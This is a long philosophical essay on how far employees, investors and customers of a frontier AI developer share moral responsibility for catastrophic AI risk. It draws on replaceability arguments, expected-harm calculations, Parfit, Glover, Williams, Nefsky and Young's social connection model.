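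Rival AI companies may build their own systems even if Anthropic gets there first. Suppose Anthropic's system carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and a rival's later system carries a 30 per cent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if Anthropic had never existed. Defenders reply that the first company could make its rivals safer without a permanent monopoly, by influencing what people first use the technology for and which rules governments adopt.

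Anthropic may also lose the race. If the risk is 15 per cent when Anthropic wins and 30 per cent when a rival wins, and Anthropic has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the total risk is (0.4 × 15) + (0.6 × 30), or 24 per cent. That is still lower than the 30 per cent risk without Anthropic. But Anthropic's presence may make its rivals hurry. If this raises the risk from a rival's victory above 40 per cent, the total exceeds 30 per cent, and Anthropic makes everyone less safe even though it is the safest company in the race.

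All of these figures are guesses, and it matters whose we use. According to a Jotwell review of his work on risk, Oberdiek rejects both the actual odds and the risk-taker's own beliefs as the standard. The actual odds depend too much on how we describe the situation, and a reckless person may sincerely believe he is being careful. Oberdiek asks instead how a person could justify her description of the risk to others, given the evidence. On this standard, a developer can't rely on an optimistic estimate that it couldn't defend to the people it endangers.

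### The rule against doomsday machines

Some critics think this arithmetic misses the point. In an online argument about Anthropic, one compared "don't build a doomsday machine" with "don't commit murder". He agreed that we should ultimately judge actions by their consequences, but he thought people are bad at predicting them and do better if they treat certain acts as forbidden. Suppose an assassin says he will kill two people unless you kill one of them. Most of us think you may not, even though one death is better than two.

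Anthropic's defender replied that the ban on murder is a special case. Nearly everyone keeps it, everyone benefits from it, and if you don't kill your neighbour, he normally stays alive. If Anthropic stopped, the other companies would carry on and everyone might die anyway. Ordinary prohibitions also weaken when others are already breaking them. The defender thought, for example, that Allied soldiers were right to kill Nazi soldiers, and that a country with nuclear-armed enemies needn't give up its own weapons first.

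The critic argued that if several people are trying to murder a man, it would still be wrong to try to murder him by a method slightly less likely to work. The defender instead compared the developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic replied that surgeons need consent, and that someone who cut open a sick stranger without asking could expect to be prosecuted.

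A developer differs from a murderer in not wanting anyone dead, and from a surgeon in not having permission. A closer comparison may be a man who lights a small fire in the path of a forest fire, to burn off the fuel before it arrives. He endangers nearby houses without asking the owners, but he may be justified if he knows what he is doing, the forest fire is really coming and he has no time to ask. Critics can challenge whether a developer meets each of these conditions. The last is probably the hardest to meet, because AI companies have had years to ask.

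The critic also denied that powerful AI is inevitable, arguing that governments could ban the largest training runs. He compared companies that treat it as inevitable to a general who says the same of war and so never takes responsibility for starting one. He added that if a company gave up a business worth billions because it feared human extinction, the news would frighten many people, including staff at rival companies. The defender doubted that Anthropic's stopping would significantly affect the other companies, and no one has tested this.

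The critic did allow that it might be acceptable, or at least only "morally murky", to build such a system while loudly telling the public that the whole industry should be shut down and lobbying hard for that result. The defender took this as a concession that good enough reasons can override the rule. Another participant disagreed, arguing that such a company would be doing something more like asking for consent, because it would have told people what it was doing and given them a real chance to stop it.

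That seems the better reading, and it is easier for supporters to check. It is hard for them to know whether a developer has lowered the risk of extinction by three percentage points, but they can see whether it asks governments to restrain it along with everyone else. On this point, critics cite Anthropic's reaction to New York's RAISE bill, which set safety duties for companies that spend more than $100 million on computing power to train their largest models. Anthropic complained of unclear definitions and warned that smaller companies might face multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations. The bill's author called parts of this misleading, since the bill didn't apply to small companies. One dispute doesn't show that Anthropic opposes regulation, and its defenders say it has supported more regulation than its main rivals have. But it has not done what the critic's exception would require.

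### The two bombs

Another critic proposed that anyone planning something dangerous should imagine how people would react if they found out. He thought that if the public understood what AI companies were doing, there would be riots worldwide. A defender of Anthropic asked why people had not rioted against the makers of nuclear weapons, which also put everyone at risk. The reply was that countries build nuclear weapons with the aim of not using them, whereas AI companies keep building and using more powerful systems because doing so is profitable.

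The defender answered by comparing two bombs, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Alice's has a 90 per cent chance of exploding into "rainbows and lollipops" and curing cancer. Bob's has a 90 per cent chance of never going off and having good effects by deterring enemies. The defender doubted that people with ordinary moral views would be furious with Alice but forgive Bob because he had built his bomb not to be used.

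If we excuse the makers of nuclear weapons because deterrence did more good than harm, we should at least ask whether AI will too. But the nuclear example gives us no reason to excuse either the weapon makers or AI developers, since someone who thinks that nobody may take a 10 per cent chance with everyone's lives can condemn both. Suppose Bob has built a bomb with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Alice builds one just like it because he did. Although her bomb is no worse than his, it raises the chance that everyone dies from 10 to 19 per cent, assuming that the risks are independent.

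Alice's defence also differs from the careful developer's, because she offers people a cure for cancer in return for the danger, whereas the careful developer claims to reduce the danger itself. Some supporters of AI argue as Alice might, saying that faster progress could save people alive now, including their own relatives, who would otherwise die of disease. Their opponents answer that avoiding extinction is well worth a few years' delay, and ask who gave the companies the right to make this trade-off for everybody else.

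### Three verdicts

We can now separate three verdicts on what a developer is doing.

The developer may plausibly be doing no wrong if the risk is tiny, or if it greatly lowers the danger that everyone already faces and has some reasonable substitute for their consent. Its supporters would then have no wrongdoing to be complicit in, though they could still act badly in other ways, for instance by lying to recruits.

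Or the developer may have reasons that outweigh the wrong it commits. McCarthy imagines that you fall ill and can save your life only by taking a drug from someone else's stockpile without permission. Taking it infringes the owner's right but is permissible. Some philosophers say that acting against a right always *infringes* it, but *violates* it only if the act lacks sufficient justification. Robert Nozick thought that rights almost never give way, but he left room for an exception to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

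You would still owe the drug's owner something, such as a replacement. If a developer is in a similar position, it owes the public honesty about the danger and as much safety as it can manage, and it should stop when its reason for continuing no longer holds. A supporter would be complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account, but she would have a good defence. It seems fair to expect her to press the developer to meet these duties, since she relies on its justification too.

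Finally, the developer may be acting wrongly, without sufficient justification. The charge of complicity then applies in full to its supporters. A supporter might still argue that she has a good enough reason of her own, perhaps that she works there to make its models less dangerous, but she can't rely on the company's justification because it has none.

Some of a developer's acts may be wrong and others not. For example, it may do nothing wrong by publishing a method for testing models, but act wrongly by rushing out a model that it hasn't tested. Supporters who fund the company as a whole can't choose which of these acts their money supports.

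If the danger is as high as Carlsmith thinks, the hardest view to defend is that the developer does nothing wrong, because the risk is large and most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it. The main question is then whether the wrong is outweighed, which depends heavily on whether the developer makes everyone safer.

### When a supporter is unsure

Most thoughtful supporters won't be certain of any of the three. Suppose a programmer with an offer from a frontier developer gives a 45 per cent chance to no wrong, 25 per cent to an outweighed wrong and 30 per cent to a plain wrong. She may be tempted to conclude that the developer is probably justified and take the job.

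If engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance that an aircraft has a faulty engine, the airline shouldn't fly it just because the engine is probably fine. Delaying a safe flight is much better than flying a dangerous one. In the same way, the programmer should ask how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a job candidate scores joining the developer at +10 if it does no wrong, because she would be helping a careful company, and at +4 if it does wrong that is outweighed. She scores joining at −40 if the wrong is not outweighed, because she would be helping the developer risk people's lives. Staying away scores 0. If she gives these three cases probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, the expected value of joining is (0.45 × 10) + (0.25 × 4) − (0.30 × 40), or −6.5. She therefore has reason to refuse even though she thinks the developer is more likely than not to be justified.

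The numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the answer. If she scores helping with a plain wrong at −15, joining comes out at +1. Someone who thinks the careful company is humanity's best chance would also score joining much higher than 10, and would see refusing as the dangerous choice. So she can't ignore a 30 per cent credence that the developer is doing a plain wrong, but that credence alone doesn't decide whether she should join.

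Someone stricter might say that she shouldn't weigh complicity against benefits at all, and must refuse if there is any chance of plain wrongdoing. This rule has the same problem as the toaster example, because almost any employer might do serious wrong, so anyone following it would have to turn down almost every job. As with risks to life, the rule needs a limit, and it is just as hard to say where that limit should be.

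Giving only a little doesn't resolve a small investor's doubts. If her contribution to the wrong shrinks with the amount she gives, so does the good she might do, so a smaller investment doesn't turn a negative total into a positive one. On Kutz's account, the small size of her investment helps her even less if she is a participant, because her accountability for what the group does doesn't depend on how much difference she makes.

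The programmer can reduce some of her uncertainty by checking the facts before she signs anything, such as whether the developer tests its models properly and whether it supports laws that would bind it. But whether a company may endanger people in order to lower their overall risk is a moral question, and she won't find the answer in its safety reports. She should also be suspicious if her doubts fade after she hears the salary. If she takes the job and the developer turns out to be doing wrong, she can't claim that she never considered the possibility.

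## Does it matter if someone else would have given the same support?

The programmer who has doubts about a frontier developer's job offer may reason that the company has plenty of applicants, so if she declines, someone about as good will accept and the same models will come out at about the same time. An investor can reason the same way about a funding round in which the company has more offers of money than it needs. Both can accept that the company is doing wrong and still claim that their refusal would change nothing. A man who lends a burglar his tools could make the same argument if the burglar would have broken in anyway.

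### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gave this argument its best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart). In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

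Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness results, should tell George to take the job. Williams disagreed. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we knowingly fail to prevent as for what we do. On that view, other people's plans would settle what George must do. He would have to work on weapons because a keener chemist wanted the post, and could refuse again if that chemist lost interest. Williams thought that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and that a man loses his integrity if he drops his deepest convictions whenever a calculation of happiness goes against them.

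Williams argues that a utilitarian can't reach the same answer by counting George's guilt as a harm. If taking the job is right, the guilt is irrational, and in any case it is only one man's bad feeling.

But Williams thought that what others will do sometimes matters. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, though he denied that this was obvious. Supporting an AI developer falls between the two cases. The stakes that supporters describe are far larger than Jim's, but the deaths are uncertain, and the people at risk aren't in front of them, begging them to accept.

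### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the utilitarian side. He began his 1975 paper on making no difference (published in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) by warning that if "someone else will do it" is a good defence, it defends nearly anything, since somebody will always apply to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. Yet he found the defence hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences, and he didn't try to refute it in every case. He argued that the claim is true less often than people think.

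People sometimes treat a small difference as no difference. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. They later develop moral qualms, so on the next raid each bandit takes only one of the hundred beans on every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which he called the principle of divisibility. He made an exception for sharp thresholds, such as elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who is winning easily does nothing.

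A bit more money generally buys a bit more computing power, so an investor's money is more like the beans than the vote. But the principle doesn't address the older colleague's argument that someone else would take the job if George refused it. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home, a bandit who stays at home saves no beans.

For cases like that, Glover relied on side effects. If George takes the weapons job, he gives up other research that might have been useful, whereas the keen chemist probably wouldn't have looked for useful research. Taking the job may also make weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who value George's opinion. Refusing on principle may do the opposite, and lets him campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to lie every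 day, and Glover doubted that people can confine that habit to one part of their lives.

Side effects can also reinforce themselves. When some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop too. Glover called such processes spirals and admitted that it is hard to predict when one will start. A well-known researcher who refuses to join an AI developer might start one, but most applicants aren't well known. Glover conceded that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects might not outweigh the reasons for taking the job.

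Jonathan Glover had little patience with refusing to do wrong when someone else would do it anyway. Alexander Solzhenitsyn had said that a brave man lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this but thought it a poor guide to action when others suffer for it. In Bernard Williams's example, Jim can save nineteen people by shooting one. If someone in Jim's place said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see an admirable trait that was too strong. If he said he had read an article by Williams and must keep his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover would think him too pleased with his own virtue.

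### From charity to harmful work

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applied the argument that someone else would have done the job anyway to career choice. In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but if she turned the job down, a slightly weaker candidate would save nine. Taking the job therefore makes a difference of only one life a week. She would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving most of the money away, because whoever would have had that job instead would probably keep the salary.

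The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates much of her pay. The company would have filled the post anyway, so by taking it she adds little or nothing to its emissions. MacAskill thinks the people most threatened by climate change would all want her to take the job if they understood the facts. He concludes that such a job can be "ethically preferable" to a harmless one that pays less, not merely permissible.

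MacAskill doesn't extend this to hitmen, concentration camp guards or child traffickers, whose careers he calls reprehensible. But someone else would have done their jobs too, so replaceability can't be what separates them from the engineer. Part of his answer is that hitmen intend the harm, whereas the engineer only foresees it. AI developers don't intend a catastrophe, so working for one looks more like the engineer's job, though it may be far more dangerous.

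MacAskill's case is strongest when nobody ends up worse off. For that, a replacement must be certain to appear and to do at least as much harm, and Sophie must give her money away. An AI engineer who keeps her salary gives nothing to the people she puts at risk, and if there is a small chance that her post would have stayed empty, they bear some extra risk because of her.

MacAskill also tried to answer Williams. Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than resigning would have. He argues that if someone objects to an industry only because of the harm it does, and refuses to join it when joining would reduce that harm, she has misunderstood what her own commitment requires. That would be a fair reply to some people in George's position, but it wouldn't persuade a George who objects to making poison gas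 himself, however much is made in total.

Even if all that matters is the difference a person's support makes, that difference is harder to estimate than it looks. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, pointed out that one choice sets off a chain of replacements. If George takes the weapons job, the keen chemist who would otherwise have taken it will go somewhere else, perhaps to another weapons laboratory, and the world may be no safer. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warned that people need detailed analysis before they can be confident that replaceability makes their impact small. It said that someone who fits a job well is probably hard to replace, and suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

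### An investor's 410 deaths

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a $10 billion funding round. The developer spends the money on its next model, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive. That is 8.2 million extra expected deaths (the average number if we could run the gamble many times). The investor supplied a thousandth of the money, so if we assign her a thousandth of the effect, her share is 8,200 expected deaths.

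But suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that someone else would have put in the same $10 million if she hadn't. Her money then has only a 5 per cent chance of making a difference, which reduces the 8,200 to 410.

| Chance that someone replaces her | If the developer adds 0.1 points of risk | If the developer removes 0.1 points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 8,200 expected deaths | 8,200 deaths prevented |
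| 95 per cent | 410 expected deaths | 410 deaths prevented |
| 99.99 per cent | Fewer than one expected death | Fewer than one death prevented |

The figures are invented, but they show that even a high chance of replacement offers little comfort when the stakes are this large. Few people would make an ordinary investment that they expected to kill 410 people. To bring the expected deaths below one, the investor would need to be about 99.99 per cent sure of being replaced, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

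Replaceability also can't turn a bad investment into a good one or the reverse, because it shrinks the harm and the benefit alike. Supporters therefore weaken their case when they say both that the careful company needs their help to stay ahead and that it would have got the same help without them. The more an investor relies on being replaceable, the less good she can claim to do by investing. She can consistently say, as Jaan Tallinn does, that her money is replaceable and that she will do something valuable with the profits, but that defends only how she uses the profits.

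What her would-be replacement does with his money could also change the total. If she invests, he still has his $10 million. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that he puts it into an equally dangerous rival. Her decision then adds 0.95 × 0.4 × 8,200, or 3,116 expected deaths, to the original 410. If he would buy government bonds instead, the total stays at 410.

### The chance of tipping the balance

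Attributing exactly a thousandth of the effect to the investor assumes that each dollar adds a little danger. But $10 million may be too small to affect anything the company does.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered a similar excuse for buying factory-farmed chicken, that one purchase makes no difference. If a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale, most purchases have no effect, but one in 25 leads the shop to order 25 more chickens. A buyer who doesn't know whether hers is that purchase should expect to cause one death on average (1/25 × 25). The post *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) calls cases like this "triggering" cases.

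The same reasoning applies to AI funding if the developer enlarges its model only each time it raises another $1 billion. A $10 million investment then has a one in a hundred chance of triggering the next increase. On the figures above, each increase would cause 820,000 expected deaths, so the investment would still cause 8,200 expected deaths.

A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog points out that Kagan's reasoning depends on the buyer not knowing where her purchase falls in the crate. If she knew that hers was the third sale, she would know that it triggered nothing. An investor often has this kind of knowledge. If a company has announced that it turned away $5 billion, for example, she can be fairly sure that her $10 million isn't what lets it build the bigger model.

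In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Mark Budolfson (2018) rejects Kagan's answer, along with similar ones from Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit. He thinks they wrongly treat the expected effect of one more purchase as if it were the average effect of all purchases. Shops throw food away and suppliers hold more than they need, so one fewer sale may have almost no chance of changing how many animals farmers raise. Similarly, if the developer keeps $2 billion in reserve and would make the model smaller only if the reserve ran out, the investor's chance of affecting the model's size may be one in 100,000 instead of one in 100. That would reduce her figure from 8,200 expected deaths to about eight, before any allowance for replacement.

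This is a good objection to assuming the average, and it probably matters a great deal for small shareholders. It is weaker for early investors, who invest before the company has any reserve. A company that takes in less money this year also has a smaller reserve next year, when it might need it, so some of the missing effect is only delayed.

### When everyone is replaceable

An Oxford Uehiro Centre post replying to MacAskill quoted a man called Allen, who said he had worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. Allen asked how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had done, and answered, "More than they have ever made." The traders as a group were not replaceable, even if each of them might have been.

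The investors in our AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose people who fear AI supply $3 billion of the $10 billion, in 300 shares of $10 million, and investors without such fears are ready to supply another $1 billion. If one worried investor drops out, someone else will almost certainly replace her, so each correctly estimates that her own investment adds about 410 expected deaths. The 300 estimates add up to 123,000. But if all 300 dropped out, the other investors would replace only 100 of them, leaving the company $2 billion short and reducing expected deaths by 1.64 million. The total of the individual estimates is too low because the worried investors are mostly counting on the same replacements, who can't replace everyone at once.

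The investor might ask which policy people like her should follow, rather than what her single act would change. Glover considered a version of this question, "what if everyone did it?", and thought it useless. He drew on David Lyons's argument that we have to describe the act fully. If "it" means taking a weapons job that an equally good chemist would otherwise take, then everyone doing it changes nothing. If we leave that detail out, the test can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and then find that it was the only one.

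The policy argument works only if one person's choice is somehow linked to everyone else's. Worried investors can create that link by talking to each other and signing a public pledge that takes effect once enough people have joined. Each signature makes the others more likely. Early investors in AI safety circles could have done this, since many of them knew each other and took the same advice.

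Some decision theorists think that agents' choices can be linked without any communication. Suppose two copies of one computer program are in separate rooms, each choosing whether to cooperate. Neither can affect the other, but they will choose the same thing, so each does well to choose as if it were choosing for both. Functional decision theory applies this to any agents who reason in sufficiently similar ways. On that view, an investor who tells herself "I am replaceable, so I may invest" is in effect deciding what everyone who reasons like her will do. Tallinn has accepted this as a fair criticism of his investments in AI.

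Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that this reasoning works for people. He suspects that human choices are hardly correlated in the way it requires, because people don't follow clean decision procedures and differ in their moral intuitions, trust in others, and attitudes to risk and money. He thinks that if someone worked out the mathematics, the group whose choices move with yours might be little more than copies of you in other possible universes. Another participant in the discussion replied that correlation can come in degrees, so people who are fairly like you should count a little.

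A weak correlation between investors' decisions may not be enough to affect the company. Suppose our investor's refusal were correlated with a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that each of the other 299 would refuse. We should expect about three more refusals, and the waiting investors would replace everyone who refused. More than a hundred would have to refuse before the company was affected. Worried people who want to use the policy argument would do better to organise than to hope that they think alike.

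Dai turned Anthropic down because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take a personal part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in its favour. A less worried investor could have replaced his money, but not his approval. His wish to take no part is closer to George's.

### Helping without making a difference

Some philosophers reject an assumption behind the calculation that Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the inefficacy argument. It holds that if an act makes no difference to a bad outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to avoid the act.

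Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) distinguishes helping to bring something about from making a difference to it. When a crowd pushes a stuck bus, the bus might move just as far without any one person, but each person pushing can still have helped. On her account, roughly, an act can help if the outcome isn't already settled and might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Pushing a bus that is already rolling downhill is superfluous, so it doesn't help.

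Nefsky mostly wanted to explain why we have reason to do our bit for good causes, but her account also works quite well for investors. Someone who buys shares while the developer is still struggling to raise money helps it, even if the round would have succeeded without that purchase. Someone whose offer the company turns away doesn't help. The account's implications for George are less clear. If the laboratory is certain to fill the post, there seems to be no real possibility that the research will fail for lack of chemists, so his work may be superfluous in Nefsky's sense.

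Critics can ask why helping matters if the outcome is the same either way. In the bus example, people often want to share the credit, but that doesn't show that they had a reason to push. Nefsky's best answer may be that people in the crowd need some reason to start pushing. If each person has a reason to push only when her own push is decisive, and no single push is, then nobody has a reason to push and the bus doesn't move.

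Christopher Kutz goes further. On his view, George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons because he would be doing his part in its project, regardless of the keen chemist who wanted his job. Like the airmen over Dresden, George can't clear himself by pointing out that others would have done the same. Gardner disagreed with Kutz about causes but would probably agree here, since he too counted help as complicity even when the wrongdoer could have managed without it.

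That seems right about complicity, but it doesn't settle whether George should take the job. If his presence really would save lives, those lives have to be weighed against his share of responsibility for the weapons. Replaceability can help to justify taking the job, but it can't show that he took no part in the work.

### Mice and money

Economists have tested whether people do worse things when they think someone else would do them anyway. In *Morals and Markets*, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) had people in Germany choose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory's needs, and the experimenters paid to keep the ones that participants saved. When people decided alone, 45.9 per cent let the mouse die for €10 or less. Other participants traded in a market, where a seller in charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split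 €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. Of these sellers, 72.2 per cent would accept €10 or less, as would 75.9 per cent of sellers in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

Only the larger market closely resembles the investor's situation, because a seller there could think that another seller would make the deal if she didn't. But most of the increase had already appeared with one buyer and one seller, where no one else could have made the deal. Sharing the guilt with a buyer, or seeing that other people were willing to trade, may explain the increase better than replaceability does.

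In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) isolated the excuse that one's own choice makes no difference. Some participants chose alone between money and the life of one mouse. Others chose at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice would die if even one person took the money. A larger share of people took the money in the groups, and their beliefs about whether their own decision would matter explained much of the difference. The effect also appeared when the experimenters replaced the mice with a charitable donation.

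The people in groups may not have been just making excuses, because someone who cared only about the number of dead mice would have a better reason to take the money in a group than alone. If each of the other seven took the money as often as the lone participants did in 2013, the chance that all seven would refuse was about 1.4 per cent, and only then would one more person taking the money kill the eight mice. Taking the money would therefore kill 0.014 × 8, or about 0.11, mice on average, compared with one for someone deciding alone. But at those rates all eight people would refuse less than 1 per cent of the time, so the mice would nearly always die, even though most people deciding alone would have spared one.

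Repetition, rather than the market, seems to have weakened people's scruples in the market experiment. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the traders had acted repeatedly while the people deciding alone had chosen once. They found a similar gap when they repeated that comparison, but it disappeared when people deciding alone also had to choose repeatedly. This doesn't undermine the experiment with groups of eight, in which people deciding alone and people in groups could each choose only once.

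Repetition may matter for supporters too. An engineer who stays at an AI company in effect decides each working day that someone else would do her job if she left. She can test that belief by asking her manager how long her post would stay empty, but the longer she has relied on it while earning a salary, the more reason she has not to ask.

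## How is responsibility shared among many supporters?

An engineer who expects someone else to take over her job can also tell herself that she is only one of thousands who help the company. If one of its models killed a million people, nearly all its employees, investors and customers could truthfully say that they had contributed only a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the results.

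Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. This approach also makes failures harder to fix. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and the most prominent cause in its report was a "failure of imagination". Thompson points out that nobody could tell from this which jobs the government needed to change.

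Thompson thinks we can often find responsible individuals if we describe the failure more narrowly. An oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Perhaps no single person caused the damage to the Gulf, but particular people neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. We may never find the person who caused an AI disaster, but we might find the manager who released a model before the tests had finished and the investor who pressed him to do it. The investor can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know which test the company would skip. He expects competent officials to anticipate common kinds of fault, and companies in a race commonly cut corners.

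Some philosophers think that responsibility can disappear in a group. Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even if none of its members is. Braham and van Hees consider such conclusions too quick in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). Elsewhere, they distinguish a real void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from cases where different people are responsible for different features of it. The manager and the investor seem to be in the second kind of case.

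### Three ways to divide a disaster

Suppose an AI disaster kills a million people, and 5,000 supporters had helped the developer: 10 major backers, 500 employees and 4,490 customers. We could hold each supporter responsible for an equal share of the deaths, for a share that reflects their power and contribution, or for every death. For the unequal shares, suppose the backers together account for 50 per cent of the deaths, the employees for 40 per cent and the customers for 10 per cent.

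| Method | Each backer | Each employee | Each customer | Sum for all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 200 deaths | 200 deaths | 200 deaths | 1 million |
| Shares by power and contribution | 50,000 deaths | 800 deaths | About 22 deaths | 1 million |
| Full responsibility for each | 1 million deaths | 1 million deaths | 1 million deaths | 5 billion |

Equal shares are clearly unfair, because they make someone who paid for help with her emails as responsible as someone who paid for a data centre. Unequal shares are more plausible, but both methods dilute each person's responsibility as more supporters join. If another 5,000 customers had signed up, everyone's equal share would have fallen from 200 deaths to 100, although just as many people would have died. Both methods also assign all the deaths to supporters, leaving none for the executives who ran the company. If we reserve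 half the deaths for the executives, each employee's share falls from 800 to 400, even though working for reckless bosses doesn't make her own work less serious.

Full responsibility avoids this but seems to count 5,000 times as many deaths as there were. That is a problem only if responsibility is a fixed total, so that one person's share leaves less for the others. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate in which two of the three judges vote for the winner. The winner and those two judges could each have changed the result by acting differently, so each made the difference, even though there was only one victory.

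### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing up the total can also lead people to make bad decisions. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped by rising floodwater, and four people must stand on a platform to work the lift that will save them. Four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share of the rescue is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive without you, so ten people will die needlessly.

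Now suppose there are only three others, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, so on the share view you should leave and save the fifty. But without you, all hundred miners die. Parfit concluded that we should compare how many people will live under each choice.

Suppose a dangerous project will kill a hundred people, and it needs money from each of four backers, whom nobody could replace. Each backer may think of herself as responsible for 25 deaths, but she could prevent all hundred by refusing. When deciding whether to give, she should count all hundred.

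But looking only at the difference each person makes would excuse both of the arsonists who dropped matches in the same house. In a similar case from Parfit, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Parfit thinks both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid including bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is excluded because the gunmen could have prevented the death without him.

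This test is harder to apply to the 300 worried investors, 100 of whom the company could have replaced. If any 101 of them had refused to invest, the company would have been short of money, so a vast number of groups tie for the smallest, and every investor belongs to some of them. Parfit noticed a similar difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, and said his rule needed an addition.

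Parfit has a better principle for cases like this, which he applies to torturers much like Glover's bandits. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that worsens the pain of a thousand victims by too little to notice, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit holds that each acts wrongly if he knows how the buttons work and believes that enough others will press theirs. A worried investor who knows what her funding round will pay for is in a similar position, provided the developer does increase the danger, but a customer who has never heard that AI might be dangerous is not.

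The most plausible view seems to combine parts of the last two methods in the table. If a gunman kills a shopkeeper while an accomplice keeps watch, the lookout must answer for the whole killing, not just a share of it, but he may deserve much less blame than the gunman. We can treat supporters the same way. Each must answer for the whole disaster to which she contributed, and Lepora and Goodin's four factors help us judge how much blame she deserves. Blame doesn't have a fixed total to be divided among supporters, so recruiting another accomplice doesn't reduce anyone's blame.

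### Blame and putting things right

If a guest drops a glass in your kitchen and goes home, you aren't to blame for the mess, but you should probably sweep it up before someone steps on the glass. So responsibility for putting things right can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, built a theory on this distinction. Her main example was sweatshops. Shoppers buy cheap clothes from retailers, who buy them from manufacturers, who pay factories to sew them. Most of these people follow the accepted rules and want nobody to suffer, but the workers still suffer. Young thought the usual model of responsibility, which involves finding a guilty party, works badly here. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to work with others to change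 it. As *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains, this responsibility is political, and shoppers can have it even though they do nothing morally wrong by buying clothes.

AI differs from Young's case, the clothing trade, because we know which companies are taking the risks, and Young still wanted to blame identifiable wrongdoers. But the problem resembles the clothing trade in part, because each AI company can say that its rivals force it to hurry, and no single company can end the race.

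Young offered four measures of how much to expect of someone: their power to change the system, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act through existing groups. These measures could be applied, for example, to a donor who gave a developer $20 million in its early years, a careers adviser who recommends jobs there, and an ordinary customer who pays for its chatbot.

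| Measure | Major donor | Careers adviser | Ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | She knows the company's leaders and can pay for independent scrutiny, but can't take her gift back. | He influences who applies, and can change his advice today. | She can cancel a subscription. |
| Privilege | She has status and access, though no shares. | He has a salary and contacts inside the company. | She saves some time at work. |
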